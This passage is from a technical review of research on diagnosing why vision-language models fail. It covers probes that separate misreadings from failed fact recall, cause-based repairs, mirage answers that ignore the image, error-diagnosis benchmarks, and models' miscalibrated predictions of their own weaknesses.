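Leaving aside the degraded pictures, unknown facts were usually the most common outcome, at 51% to 64% of the species questions and 37% to 38% of PopVQA, depending on the model. Unknown entities made up 6% to 26%. No model answered more than 21% of the species questions or 35% of PopVQA correctly.

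### Different signals at different tokens

The probes use a single pass over the picture and the question. One kind reads the hidden state of the last image token, and another reads those of the last eight prompt tokens. Both kinds draw on several of the last dozen layers. Vo and colleagues also tried attention weights near the end of the prompt. For comparison, they tested measures that need the finished answer, such as its token probabilities.

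The table shows PR-AUC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four models. The score from guessing differs a lot between decisions, so the fifth column gives the probe's improvement over guessing as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Decision | Best position for the probe | PR-AUC | Guessing level | Share of the distance | Best measure that needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
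| Entity recognised or not | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 | 48% | 77.7 |
| Degraded picture or unknown entity | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 | 96% | 59.1 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 | 47% | 56.2 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 | 7% | 52.4 |

The probes for recognition and answer success did about equally well once guessing is taken into account, although they scored 86.7 and 62.7 respectively. They barely distinguished facts the model did not know from facts it could not recall.

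The best position changes because different tokens have access to different information. When the picture comes first, a photograph of Hunter Hayes produces the same state at the last image token whether the user asks about his instrument or his birthplace. This state can indicate whether the model recognises him, but not whether it will answer that particular question. A probe at this position scored only 36.0 on answer success, not far above guessing. The last prompt tokens have access to both the picture and the question, which explains why probes there predicted answer success better. Those probes did worse than the image-token probe at classifying the picture itself, scoring 79.4 for recognition and about 66 for degraded pictures.

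Vo and colleagues' results are evidence that information about different failures is easier to decode from different places, so a researcher who probes only the end of the prompt could miss much of the information about a visual problem. The results don't show that the models use this information, because the study tested prediction and did not steer the models.

### One tree or one classifier

A single classifier could also predict all five outcomes at once. Vo and colleagues compared such a classifier with the tree, which multiplies the probabilities from its four probes along each branch. For example, if the probes give a 0.8 chance that the model recognises the entity, a 0.7 chance that it then answers wrongly, and a 0.6 chance that naming the entity won't help, the score for an unknown fact is $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.34$.

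Averaged over the five outcomes, the tree had a PR-AUC of 49.2 and the single classifier 41.2. Random guessing would average 20, because the shares of the five outcomes add up to 100%. The tree was better for all four models, by 5 to 11 points. The single classifier tended to put most cases into a few outcomes. For Llama, it assigned most cases to "unknown fact" and almost none to "success".

Vo and colleagues attribute the gap between the tree and the single classifier to the information each can use. The tree can use the image token for decisions about the picture and the prompt tokens for decisions about facts, while the single classifier has to predict everything from one kind of input. None of the single classifiers they list combined the image token with the last prompt tokens. A classifier with both might close much of the gap, which would mean that the tree's advantage comes from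 the extra information rather than its structure.

### What the 97.0 measures

Both groups in the comparison that gave 97.0 had failed the recognition test, so the probe only had to separate artificially degraded pictures from clean ones, which is much easier than detecting failed recognition. Even the mildest degradation combined visible blur, random noise, heavier compression and a quarter less resolution in each dimension, so a probe that detected only noise could score close to 100.

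The same problem affects the recognition probe, because the tree counts degraded pictures as unrecognised. Llama's guessing level of 66.3 implies that about 34% of its examples were unrecognised. Unknown entities never exceeded 26% of the original questions for any model, so degraded pictures probably made up some of the rest of Llama's unrecognised examples. Part of the 86.7 may also come from detecting corruption.

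Arranging the cases by picture quality and recognition shows which group is missing:

| | Model recognises the entity | Model doesn't recognise the entity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | Success, unrecallable fact or unknown fact | Unknown entity |
| Degraded picture | Not in the data | Visual-evidence failure |

The missing control compares degraded pictures that the model still recognises with degraded pictures that it doesn't. The procedure already produces both kinds, since a picture that fails at the third level of degradation has passed at the first and second. Both kinds have to come from the same level, or the probe could be measuring how strong the degradation is. A score well above chance would mean that the hidden state carries information about whether the degradation prevented recognition, while a score at chance would mean that the probe only detects degradation.

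A model may correctly read 50 on a slightly blurred road sign, but a system that relies on a corruption detector would still ask the user for a new photograph, even though the model doesn't need one.

Probes trained on PopVQA and tested on a second dataset, of species, scored 84.9 at separating degraded pictures from unknown entities, the best transfer of the four decisions. But both datasets degraded pictures in the same way, so a probe that only detects corruption should transfer well too. Vo and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that natural visual failures are solved. They did not test hidden objects, odd angles, tight crops or poor light.

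The guessing level of 31.4 is also puzzling, because Vo and colleagues report making the two groups equally large, which should give 50. The discrepancy neither supports nor undermines the 97.0, which is far above both figures.

Error detectors can rely on an easier cue even without artificial damage. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trained detectors on vision encoder activations to predict when a VLM would miscount. The detectors scored well, but the paper attributes this to scene complexity. Models miscount more often in complex scenes, so a detector can predict "error" for every complex scene without any information about what went wrong.

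### Facts that a model can't reach from a picture

Naming the entity in the question corrected the answers to 13% to 21% of all the original questions, depending on the model and dataset. One explanation is that the model recognises the entity too late. Language models normally retrieve facts about a named entity in their early and middle layers. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), which Vo and colleagues cite, traces failed recall to the model identifying pictured entities only after those layers.

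Suppose a hypothetical model has 40 layers and looks up facts about people in layers 5 to 15. If the prompt contains the name "Hunter Hayes", the name is available from the first layer, so the lookup layers can retrieve the fact that he plays the guitar. If the prompt contains his photograph instead, and the model needs 20 layers to identify him, it does so too late for those layers to use his identity. The model can then name him but fail to say what instrument he plays.

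Late recognition may also help explain the 53.5. The probes used only layers near the output, where an entity may be equally easy to decode whether the model recognised it early or late. A probe that recorded the layer where recognition first occurred might separate the two outcomes better. Noisy labels may be another reason. Vo and colleagues point out that a model may pass the recognition test with too coarse an idea of the entity to answer the question, and that naming the entity in the question may not fully separate a missing fact from failed recall.

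### Choosing a repair from the predicted cause

Vo and colleagues then used the tree to decide how to help the model. If the tree predicted a success, they kept the original answer. Otherwise GPT-5 carried out one of four repairs and the VLM answered again:

- For a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 generated a cleaner version of the picture.
- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 identified and briefly described it.
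- For an unrecallable fact, GPT-5 rewrote the question to include the name that the VLM itself had given for the entity.
- For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplied up to three short facts relevant to the question, based on the VLM's name for the entity.

The VLMs gave many more correct answers after these repairs:

| Model | Species questions, before → after | PopVQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.1% → 46.6% | 31.0% → 63.9% |
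| Qwen2.5 | 4.8% → 39.6% | 31.5% → 62.3% |
| Qwen3 | 6.3% → 45.6% | 30.1% → 64.3% |
| Llama | 12.1% → 45.5% | 21.9% → 55.1% |

The gains range from 31 to 39 points. In most of the eight cases, the largest part came from the unknown-fact branch, in which GPT-5 supplied facts. For example, if the question is where a frog lives and the VLM identifies it as a temple tree frog, GPT-5 may supply the fact that this frog lives in Taiwan, and the VLM then only has to repeat it. Much of the gain therefore comes from GPT-5's knowledge.

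A before-and-after comparison can't show how much the predicted causes contributed. Measuring that would require a second run that assigned the same mix of repairs to questions at random. Another useful run would supply GPT-5's facts for every question, whatever the prediction. If that run did equally well, the tree would save some calls to GPT-5 but wouldn't improve the answers.

The branch for unrecallable facts also contributed to the gains, and it is better evidence that a specific diagnosis can help, because GPT-5 added no outside facts there. Picture repair contributed too, but its effect is harder to interpret, because an image generator that "repairs" a blurred face may recognise the person and add details that the blur had removed.

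### Whether reasoning will help

The tree separates problems with the picture from problems with facts, but it has no outcome for faulty inference. A model might recognise a German town-entry sign, recall that the limit is 50 km/h, and then divide 50 by 25 to find how long a 25 km drive takes. Naming the sign in the question wouldn't correct the division, so the tree would label the fact unknown even though the model knows it. Few of the PopVQA or species questions need any inference beyond recall, so such cases should be rare in that study. But the study provides little evidence about whether a model has a distinct internal signal for bad reasoning.

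*Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer. It compares VLMs that answer directly with VLMs of the same kind that write out their reasoning first. It labels each question by whether reasoning improves accuracy and by the smallest number of tokens the model needs to answer correctly. Linear probes on the final layer of InternVL and Qwen3-VL models recovered both properties better from models trained to reason than from models trained to answer directly.

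The study also traced the signals to particular attention heads, linking those in lower layers to response length and those in higher layers to reasoning and difficulty. Scaling the output of the length heads changed how much the models wrote, with little loss of accuracy. Scaling the reasoning heads shifted the balance between perception and reasoning and improved accuracy by up to 5.3%. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they show that the heads affect what the models do.

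Still, reasoning can also correct an error of perception. A model might misread a sign as 60 when it answers at once, then look again while writing out its reasoning and correct it to 50. Conversely, a model that can't do a calculation may get it wrong with or without written reasoning, so the question is labelled "reasoning doesn't help" even though the failure was one of reasoning. The probes may also respond partly to difficulty or to the type of question. For example, a probe that detected geometry problems would often predict correctly that reasoning helps.

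*From Perception to Integration* separates individual visual judgments from their combination. Its questions cover judgments such as the number of objects or their relative positions, and one composite task requires several of these judgments together. The four models tested could make the individual judgments without written reasoning. The answer to the composite task became decodable from the hidden states only during reasoning, often well before the model stopped writing.

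The researchers trained a small detector to predict when the answer was ready and stopped the model at that point. This removed 79.1% of the reasoning tokens on MMStar and 74.5% on RealWorldQA, two general benchmarks, while accuracy rose by about three points on each. The detector tracks progress rather than failure, but the same set-up could be used to look for reasoning failures. If probes recovered every individual judgment correctly but the composite answer was wrong, the error would have arisen in combining or using the judgments.

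### Answers that don't depend on the picture

Other probes look for answers that a model would have given without the picture. Asadi and colleagues (2026) use the term *mirage* for cases where a VLM confidently answers a question about an image when no image is there, sometimes correctly. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present.

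They asked each question with and without its picture. If both responses gave the same answer in very similar words, they labelled the response given with the picture as mirage-like. If the model said it couldn't answer without the picture, they labelled the response given with it as not mirage-like. They discarded the cases in between. The label is only a proxy, since a model may read an X-ray properly and reach the same answer it would have guessed. It also applies to both correct and wrong answers, so the probes predict whether a response depends on the picture, not whether it fails.

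To stop the probes from relying on the topic of a question, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. When one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another did not, they paired the two. The members of each pair share a picture and a meaning, so they differ in little besides the label. The researchers trained linear probes on these pairs and a simple text classifier on the words of the responses. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models, where guessing gives 50.

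| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B: probe / text | Qwen3-VL-32B: probe / text |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0 / 61.9 | 72.0 / 59.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0 / 57.7 | 57.8 / 54.8 |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 68.0 / 66.7 | 57.2 / 45.5 |

When trained on the pairs, the probes beat the text classifier each time, but on two of the benchmarks the margin was sometimes tiny. When Ben-Levi and colleagues trained on all their labelled responses instead, the text classifier beat the linear probes in all six comparisons. The label can often be predicted from the words alone, so the probes' advantage depends on using the pairs.

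A different probe, which used the difference between the model's activations with and without the picture, reached 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. This score is less informative than it seems, because the label also comes from comparing the model's responses with and without the picture. Anyone who has both responses can apply the labelling rule directly, without a probe.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that two mechanisms cause mirages. With a *textual bias*, the model answers from the wording and ignores the picture. With a *spurious image*, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers as if it had seen it. Either could make a model falsely report pneumonia on a chest X-ray, but cleaning up the wording of training questions should help only with textual biases.

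They support the proposal with a measure of how much the wording of a question $Q$ helps a model find the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$ such as "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset).$$

For Ovis, this Prior Harnessing Index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the wording typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable ($e^{1.20} \approx 3.3$). On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the wording made the correct answer less probable. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD as answers to questions that a person couldn't answer without the picture, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Wording alone is therefore a poor explanation for the mirages on VQA-RAD, where the probes also worked best.

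The evidence for two mechanisms is indirect. No probe in the study was trained to tell a spurious image from a textual bias. In the closest test, Ben-Levi and colleagues divided questions from MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA into those that need the picture and those that don't, then trained a probe on each group. The probe trained on questions that don't need the picture scored 60.0% on that group and 61.4% on the other. If the groups involved different mechanisms with different directions in the hidden states, the probe should have done worse on the other group. The researchers conclude that the questions for which a person needs the picture aren't the same as those for which the model needs it, and they describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis.

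*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that *Mirage Probes* never tests a model with the wrong picture. If a model gives the same answer when one patient's X-ray is swapped for another's, its answer doesn't depend on what the X-ray shows. Swapping the picture also avoids the large change in input caused by removing it.

### Finding both kinds of error in written answers

*MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find errors in written answers about images, rather than probing the models' hidden states. The benchmark has 2,155 answers and covers six types of perception error and six types of reasoning error. In one example, someone asks how much money Carrie needs for a peach pie and a carrot cake. The answer makes a reading error when it gives the prices as 18 and 26 dollars, and a calculation error when it adds them up to 46 instead of 44.

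A model has to mark the exact words that are wrong. A marked passage counts as a match if the words it shares with a true error make up at least half of all the words that either passage covers. With $M$ matches, $P$ passages marked by the model and $G$ true errors, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{P + G}.$$

Suppose an answer lists "a cup, a spoon, and a plate", where "a cup" and "a plate" are wrong. A model that marks only "a plate" matches one of the two errors, so it scores $2 \times 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67$.

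The best general model, GPT-4o, averaged 40.6%, and only when it analysed the answer before marking the errors. A small model that Cai and colleagues trained for the task reached 53.8%. All the general models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The pattern across error types is more useful. The leading models detected over 90% of misread numbers and calculation errors, but did much worse on spatial attributes and logical errors. Perception and reasoning errors each included an easy type and a hard one, so perception errors weren't uniformly easier to find.

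The two families also come from different material. Most perception errors occurred naturally in descriptions of everyday scenes, and people had marked them. Researchers made most of the reasoning errors by altering correct solutions to maths problems. A model trained to separate the families could therefore do well by recognising mathematics or inserted errors. *MMErroR* tests diagnosis more directly by having a model pick the type of error in a chain of reasoning that may not be its own. Success on either benchmark would show that a model can judge a text, which doesn't require access to the causes of its own errors.

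### Separate measures for separate stages

*Anatomy of a Lie* (2026) measures uncertainty while a model is describing the visual evidence, before it draws a conclusion. At each token, the method adds up the probability of words from a factual list and the probability of words from an uncertain list. If $p_i$ is the factual share of that total at token $i$, the measure for a description of $n$ tokens is

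$$H_{\text{Evi}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[-p_i \log p_i - (1-p_i)\log(1-p_i)\right].$$

Each term peaks at 1 bit when the two groups are equally probable and falls to about 0.08 bits when one has 99% of the probability. A high average indicates that the model was unsure while describing the picture, however confident its conclusion is. But the measure would miss a confident misreading. If a model writes "the sign reads 60" with no tendency to hedge, its score will be low even when the sign reads 50.

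*FaithSCAN* (2026) detects answers that are unfaithful to the image by combining uncertainty from three sources: text generation, the visual input, and the interaction between the two. It does this without sampling several answers. The three signals complement each other, and how much each contributes depends on the model and the type of error. This fits Vo and colleagues' finding that no single position is best for every decision. But the detector only predicts whether an answer is unfaithful, and the signal that contributes most needn't correspond to the stage that failed.

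*Encoded but Unused* (2026) divides a VLM's errors into *representation failures*, in which the model didn't encode the visual evidence, and *utilization failures*, in which it encoded the evidence but didn't use it successfully. It estimates the share of utilization failures by using a probe to assess how often the model's representations support the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one.

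An imperfect probe would distort the measured share of errors that are utilization failures. Suppose 40 of 100 errors are utilization failures. A probe that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other 60 errors will flag $36 + 12 = 48$, which overstates the share by eight percentage points. Even a perfect probe could not separate failures to use the evidence from reasoning failures, because the model encodes the evidence in both cases.

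None of these studies trained a probe on a model's natural errors after a separate test had sorted them into misreadings and faulty inferences. PARA's interventions could supply these labels, provided that neither picture quality nor topic predicts the cause of an error.

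## What models say about their own failures

Psychologists debate whether people use one ability to judge how sure they are of an answer, or separate ones for perception, memory and reasoning. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, asked 181 young adults to rate their confidence after every answer in four tasks: comparing numbers of dots, remembering word pairs, general knowledge, and a puzzle that tested attention and working memory. For each task, they measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, allowing for how good the person was at the task. The results correlated in five of the six pairs of tasks, which suggests a partly shared ability. Another part seems specific to perception, because damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex can impair people's judgement of what they perceive but not of what they remember.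 Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, notes that people who are confident in one task tend to be confident in others, but that the match between confidence and accuracy can differ between perceptual and reasoning tasks. Double also found that people who described themselves as good at monitoring their own performance tended to be worse at it.

### Predicting which tasks will be hard

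VLMs also describe their own abilities poorly. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 27 open and 6 proprietary models to predict their accuracy on 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting, reading text and visual maths. In each prompt, they defined one kind of task, showed two example questions with images, and asked how many of 100 new questions the model would get right. The models then answered 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks. Kim and Moon scored the predictions on the 11 kinds of task for which different benchmarks ranked the models consistently.

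The open models predicted an average accuracy of 84% but achieved 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. Even when a model's predicted average is accurate, its predictions for individual tasks can be far off. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and achieved 87%, but it predicted its lowest accuracy on finding small details in large images, where it was right 94% of the time.

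Kim and Moon tested whether models could tell which of two kinds of task would be harder for them. The open models' predictions were right for 52% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. (Pairs with a larger gap in accuracy counted for more.) Predictions based on the other models' average accuracy were right for 94%, because what is hard for one model is mostly hard for all of them. When Kim and Moon asked directly which of two kinds a model would do better on, only 42% of the choices were right.

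The 52% depends somewhat on the prompt. With other example questions, it was between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%. Models also did slightly better when asked which kind would be harder for "a typical vision-language model". Those predictions matched the kind that was harder for the model itself in 59% of pairs, so they reflect a little general information about difficulty that the models' predictions about themselves don't.

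The largest difference between models' strengths was that some did relatively well on perception tasks, such as counting and reading text, and others on reasoning tasks, such as visual maths and expert-level questions. Only 14 of 26 open models correctly predicted which kind of task they were stronger on, relative to the other models, about as many as would by chance. On average, the models' predicted scores were 7 points higher on the reasoning tasks, but their actual scores were 10 points higher on the perception tasks.

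These are kinds of task rather than causes of error. The grouping is also debatable, since Kim and Moon count reading a value off a chart as reasoning. Still, if a model can't tell whether it is generally weaker at perception or reasoning, it has no reliable background knowledge for explaining a particular mistake.

### Separating self-knowledge from shared difficulty

A model could predict its own accuracy well without using any information about itself. If it has learned that visual maths is hard for VLMs in general, it can predict a low score for itself on visual maths and usually be right. Kim and Moon used a partial correlation to control for this shared difficulty.

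For each kind of task $a$, let $y_a$ be the model's accuracy, $p_a$ its prediction, and $R_a$ the average accuracy of the other open models. They fit two straight lines across the 11 kinds:

$$y_a = \alpha + \beta R_a + e_a, \qquad p_a = \alpha' + \beta' R_a + d_a.$$

The leftover $e_a$ shows where the model does better or worse than the other models' results suggest, and $d_a$ shows where it predicts it will. The score is the correlation between $e_a$ and $d_a$. A model that predicts the same accuracy for everything scores zero, as does one whose predictions only follow the shared difficulty.

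The open model GLM-4.6V-Flash illustrates the method:

| Kind of task | Actual accuracy | Leftover $e_a$ | Predicted accuracy | Leftover $d_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 81% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Visual maths | 52% | −5 | 82% | −6 |
| Small details in large images | 76% | +8 | 82% | −4 |

The model correctly predicts that it is relatively good at reading text and relatively bad at visual maths, but not that its greatest relative strength is finding small details. Across all 11 kinds of task, the partial correlation is +0.33, but this depends heavily on reading text. Among the other ten, the published residuals have a correlation of about −0.1. A single model's score is therefore very noisy, and only averages over many models mean much.

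The average for the open models was +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28, so it may be zero. With four other sets of examples, it was between +0.02 and +0.05. These results give hardly any evidence that the models know their particular weaknesses in advance.

### What appears once a model starts answering

Kim and Moon then let each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it assigned to its answers. They scored this answer probability the same way as the predictions.

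| Signal | Average partial correlation, open models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy predicted in advance | +0.12 |
| Confidence stated right after answering | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |
| Other models' answer probability | −0.01 |

With five questions, the score was above zero for 23 of the 26 models. In the last row, other models' answer probabilities on the same questions didn't follow this model's strengths and weaknesses, so the signal isn't a property of the questions.

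Answer probability has an obvious advantage over a prediction because the model has processed the actual picture and question, not just a description and two examples. When a model tries to read a small sign, it may split its probability between 50 and 60, which lowers the probability of whichever it writes. But that can't explain the whole gap, because a model that states its confidence after answering has the same advantage, and its stated confidence scored only +0.13. The model seems to lose much of the information when it has to express it as a number.

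A model may not have information about its own particular weaknesses before it starts answering. Kim and Moon trained linear probes on three models' hidden states at the point where each model was about to state its prediction. The probes detected a model's particular weaknesses no better from its own hidden states than from the other models' hidden states. The probes had only about 23 kinds of task to learn from in each test, so this is weak evidence that the information is absent.

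Answer probability alone is also a poor guide to action. Kim and Moon simulated a model that passes its weakest kinds of task to a stronger system, where a random order of the kinds scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. Ordering them by answer probability scored 0.11 with five questions per kind, while ordering them by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. The partial correlation removes shared difficulty by design, but choosing which tasks to pass on depends mostly on that difficulty. A low answer probability also doesn't show which stage is weak, because it can fall when a model is unsure of a digit or of how to divide.

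### Predicting the effect of a bad image

The models also misjudged how image quality would affect them. Kim and Moon showed them example images with blur, compression, noise, lower resolution or grey rectangles over part of the scene, and asked them to predict their own accuracy at each level of degradation. For counting, Kim and Moon varied the number of objects instead.

All 27 open models underestimated how much their accuracy falls as the number of objects rises. Twenty-two predicted nearly the same accuracy for photographs with 21 to 50 objects as for those with 1 to 3. Most models overestimated the effect of blur. Of the 25 models tested with blur, 24 predicted that their accuracy would fall, but 23 predicted too large a fall, often to zero. Part of this error comes from not accounting for guessing, since a model that sees nothing can still get some multiple-choice answers right.

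The best proprietary models predicted drops much more accurately than the open models did. Across the four kinds of damage other than lower resolution, predictions by GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points less accurate, respectively, than estimates based on the open models' average drop. The open models' predictions were 15 points less accurate than such estimates.

### What past results can teach

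A model might learn its weaknesses from its record. When Kim and Moon gave the models 15 of their earlier answers on a kind of task, marked right or wrong, the average error of their predictions fell from 22 to 12 points. Without the marks, the error fell only to 19, so the models could hardly judge their performance from the answers alone. A single line with the number of correct answers worked as well as the full record. The models also adjusted their predictions when the record was another model's, which shows they relied on the evidence in the prompt rather than checking it against knowledge of themselves.

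Kim and Moon then fine-tuned three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. For comparison, they trained each model on a different model's accuracy. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average predicted accuracy minus the actual accuracy, in points. The second is how often the model correctly chose which of two new kinds of task it would do better on.

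| Model | Before training | Trained on its own accuracy | Trained on another model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.6 / 48% | +2.3 / 53% | −7.5 / 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | +12.8 / 57% | −0.9 / 48% | −9.1 / 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +14.8 / 50% | +0.2 / 68% | +7.6 / 52% |

Training each model on its own record taught it roughly how accurate it is overall, but not which kinds of task are hard for it. Choosing by the other models' average accuracy was right in at least 94% of the same pairs, and two of the three models chose better after training on another model's results than on their own.

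The training still had some practical value. The score for handing off the kinds of task a model was weak at rose from 0.10 to 0.59 on average, but using another model's accuracy also raised it to 0.49. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about visual tasks in general.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't supply the missing knowledge either. When Kim and Moon turned it on for two models, their predictions became less overconfident, though reasoning can make models more overconfident in single answers. But Qwen3.8-27B still picked the harder kind in only 56% of pairs and Gemma 4 31B in 78%, compared with 89% for the other models' average.

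### Confidence in degraded photographs

The gap between stated confidence and answer probability also appears on single questions. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two small models to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and darkness, at three levels of severity, then recorded each model's stated confidence and the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

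Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, regardless of its accuracy. The table gives the model's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The number of wrong answers follows from the accuracy.

| Condition | Accuracy | Wrong answers, about | Stated confidence | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
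| Strong compression | 0.95 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 0.92 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 0.92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 0.22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The score of 0.92 on undamaged photographs is based on about one wrong answer out of 100. That answer had a lower probability than about 91 of the 99 right ones. Ferdous gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97, but the true uncertainty is much larger, because resampling the same 100 answers can't show how a different error would have ranked. Ferdous also calls the difference between the two signals statistically robust in four conditions, but at least three of those have only about one error each.

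The middle rows are better evidence. Together they contain about 41 errors, and answer probability did better in every row. But the damaged pictures came from the same small set, so some of those errors may involve the same photographs.

In severe darkness, Qwen2-VL-2B did no better than guessing, yet its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average answer probability by 0.06. A system that accepted answers above a fixed level of confidence would therefore have let most of the wrong ones through. Stated confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than chance, but it stayed so high that the ranking would be little help in practice. The accuracy of the second model, SmolVLM, fell from 0.97 to 0.42 in the dark, and its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.54. Ferdous could not compare SmolVLM's stated confidence because the model gave a usable number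 in only one of five trial runs.

The darkened pictures also had added noise, so darkness alone may not be the cause. The models had to choose one of the four dishes and could not say that the picture was unreadable. Ferdous did not probe hidden states, so the models may have had an internal sign of the darkness that neither measure captured.

### How far the advantage of answer probability extends

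Tests on more models show that answer probability isn't always the better signal. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stated confidence in seven models on multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, a broad and fairly easy benchmark, answer probability had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91, while stated confidence ranged from 0.46 to 0.78. On MMMU-Pro, which has hard college-level questions, stated confidence did better for most of the open models. For InternVL2.5-4B, stated confidence scored 0.78 and answer probability scored 0.32, which means the model tended to assign a higher probability to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

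Answer length matters too. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open models in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. One of their measures, token entropy, is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. For another, P(true), they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

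| Signal | Short answers | One-sentence answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In a long answer, a model may be unsure how to phrase something it has seen clearly, so uncertainty about the next word is a weaker sign of whether the answer is right. P(true) avoids this problem because it measures the model's confidence in the answer as a whole. It also did better than the model's stated confidence at every length, which suggests that a model's judgement of its own answer contains information that the stated number leaves out. None of these signals shows whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly, so some researchers train models to state separate confidences for perception and reasoning.

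### Naming the error in a given chain of reasoning

*MMErroR* directly tests whether a model can diagnose errors. Each of its 1,997 reasoning chains contains one error, which the model must classify as an error of perception, reasoning, knowledge or understanding of the question. GPT-5 wrote the faulty chains, then twenty experts checked them in three rounds and rejected any whose error could belong to more than one type.

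In one version of the test, the model is told there is an error and only has to name its type. In a harder version, it can also answer that there is no error. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses for six of the twelve models, all from early 2026 or before.

| Respondent | Told that there is an error | May answer "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, lower and higher group | 76.2% and 89.5% | Not reported |
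| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 59.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 18.1% |

Every chain contains an error, so the harder version doesn't show how often a model would find fault with correct reasoning.

The overall scores also say little about how well models separate perception errors from reasoning errors, and the tables break them down by subject rather than by type of error. The types are very unequal in number:

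| Type of error | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 44.1% |
| Perception | 31.8% |
| Question comprehension | 12.4% |
| Reasoning | 11.7% |

A model that always answered "knowledge" would score 44.1%, more than Llama 4 Maverick or Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct scored. A model that correctly identified every other type of error but missed every reasoning error would score 88%.

A correct diagnosis can help a model find the right answer. On 200 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 81.0% correctly when it saw only the question and 82.5% when it also saw the faulty chain. Marking the wrong step raised this to 84.0%, and naming the type of error raised it to 90.5%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.0%, 74.0%, 75.5% and 76.5% under the same four conditions, so the weaker model gained much less from the label. These labels were always correct, but a model that diagnosed itself would sometimes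 be wrong.

### Why a model's own failure is harder to diagnose

A model can sometimes diagnose a chain of reasoning by solving the problem itself and comparing. *MMErroR* provides some evidence for this. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 85.5% of the original questions correctly when it had diagnosed the chain correctly, and 74.5% when it had not. This method tends to fail when the model itself misreads the image. If a model misreads a 50 km/h sign as 60, it will probably also accept the line "the sign reads 60" in someone else's reasoning, and it has no better reading to check its own against.

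The cause of the error is also easier to find in a chain the model is given, because GPT-5 had to write that cause into the text. When a model makes its own error, the cause lies in its computation, which its written reasoning may not reflect. A model that rereads its answer can therefore mistake a use failure for a misreading, as an outside judge can.

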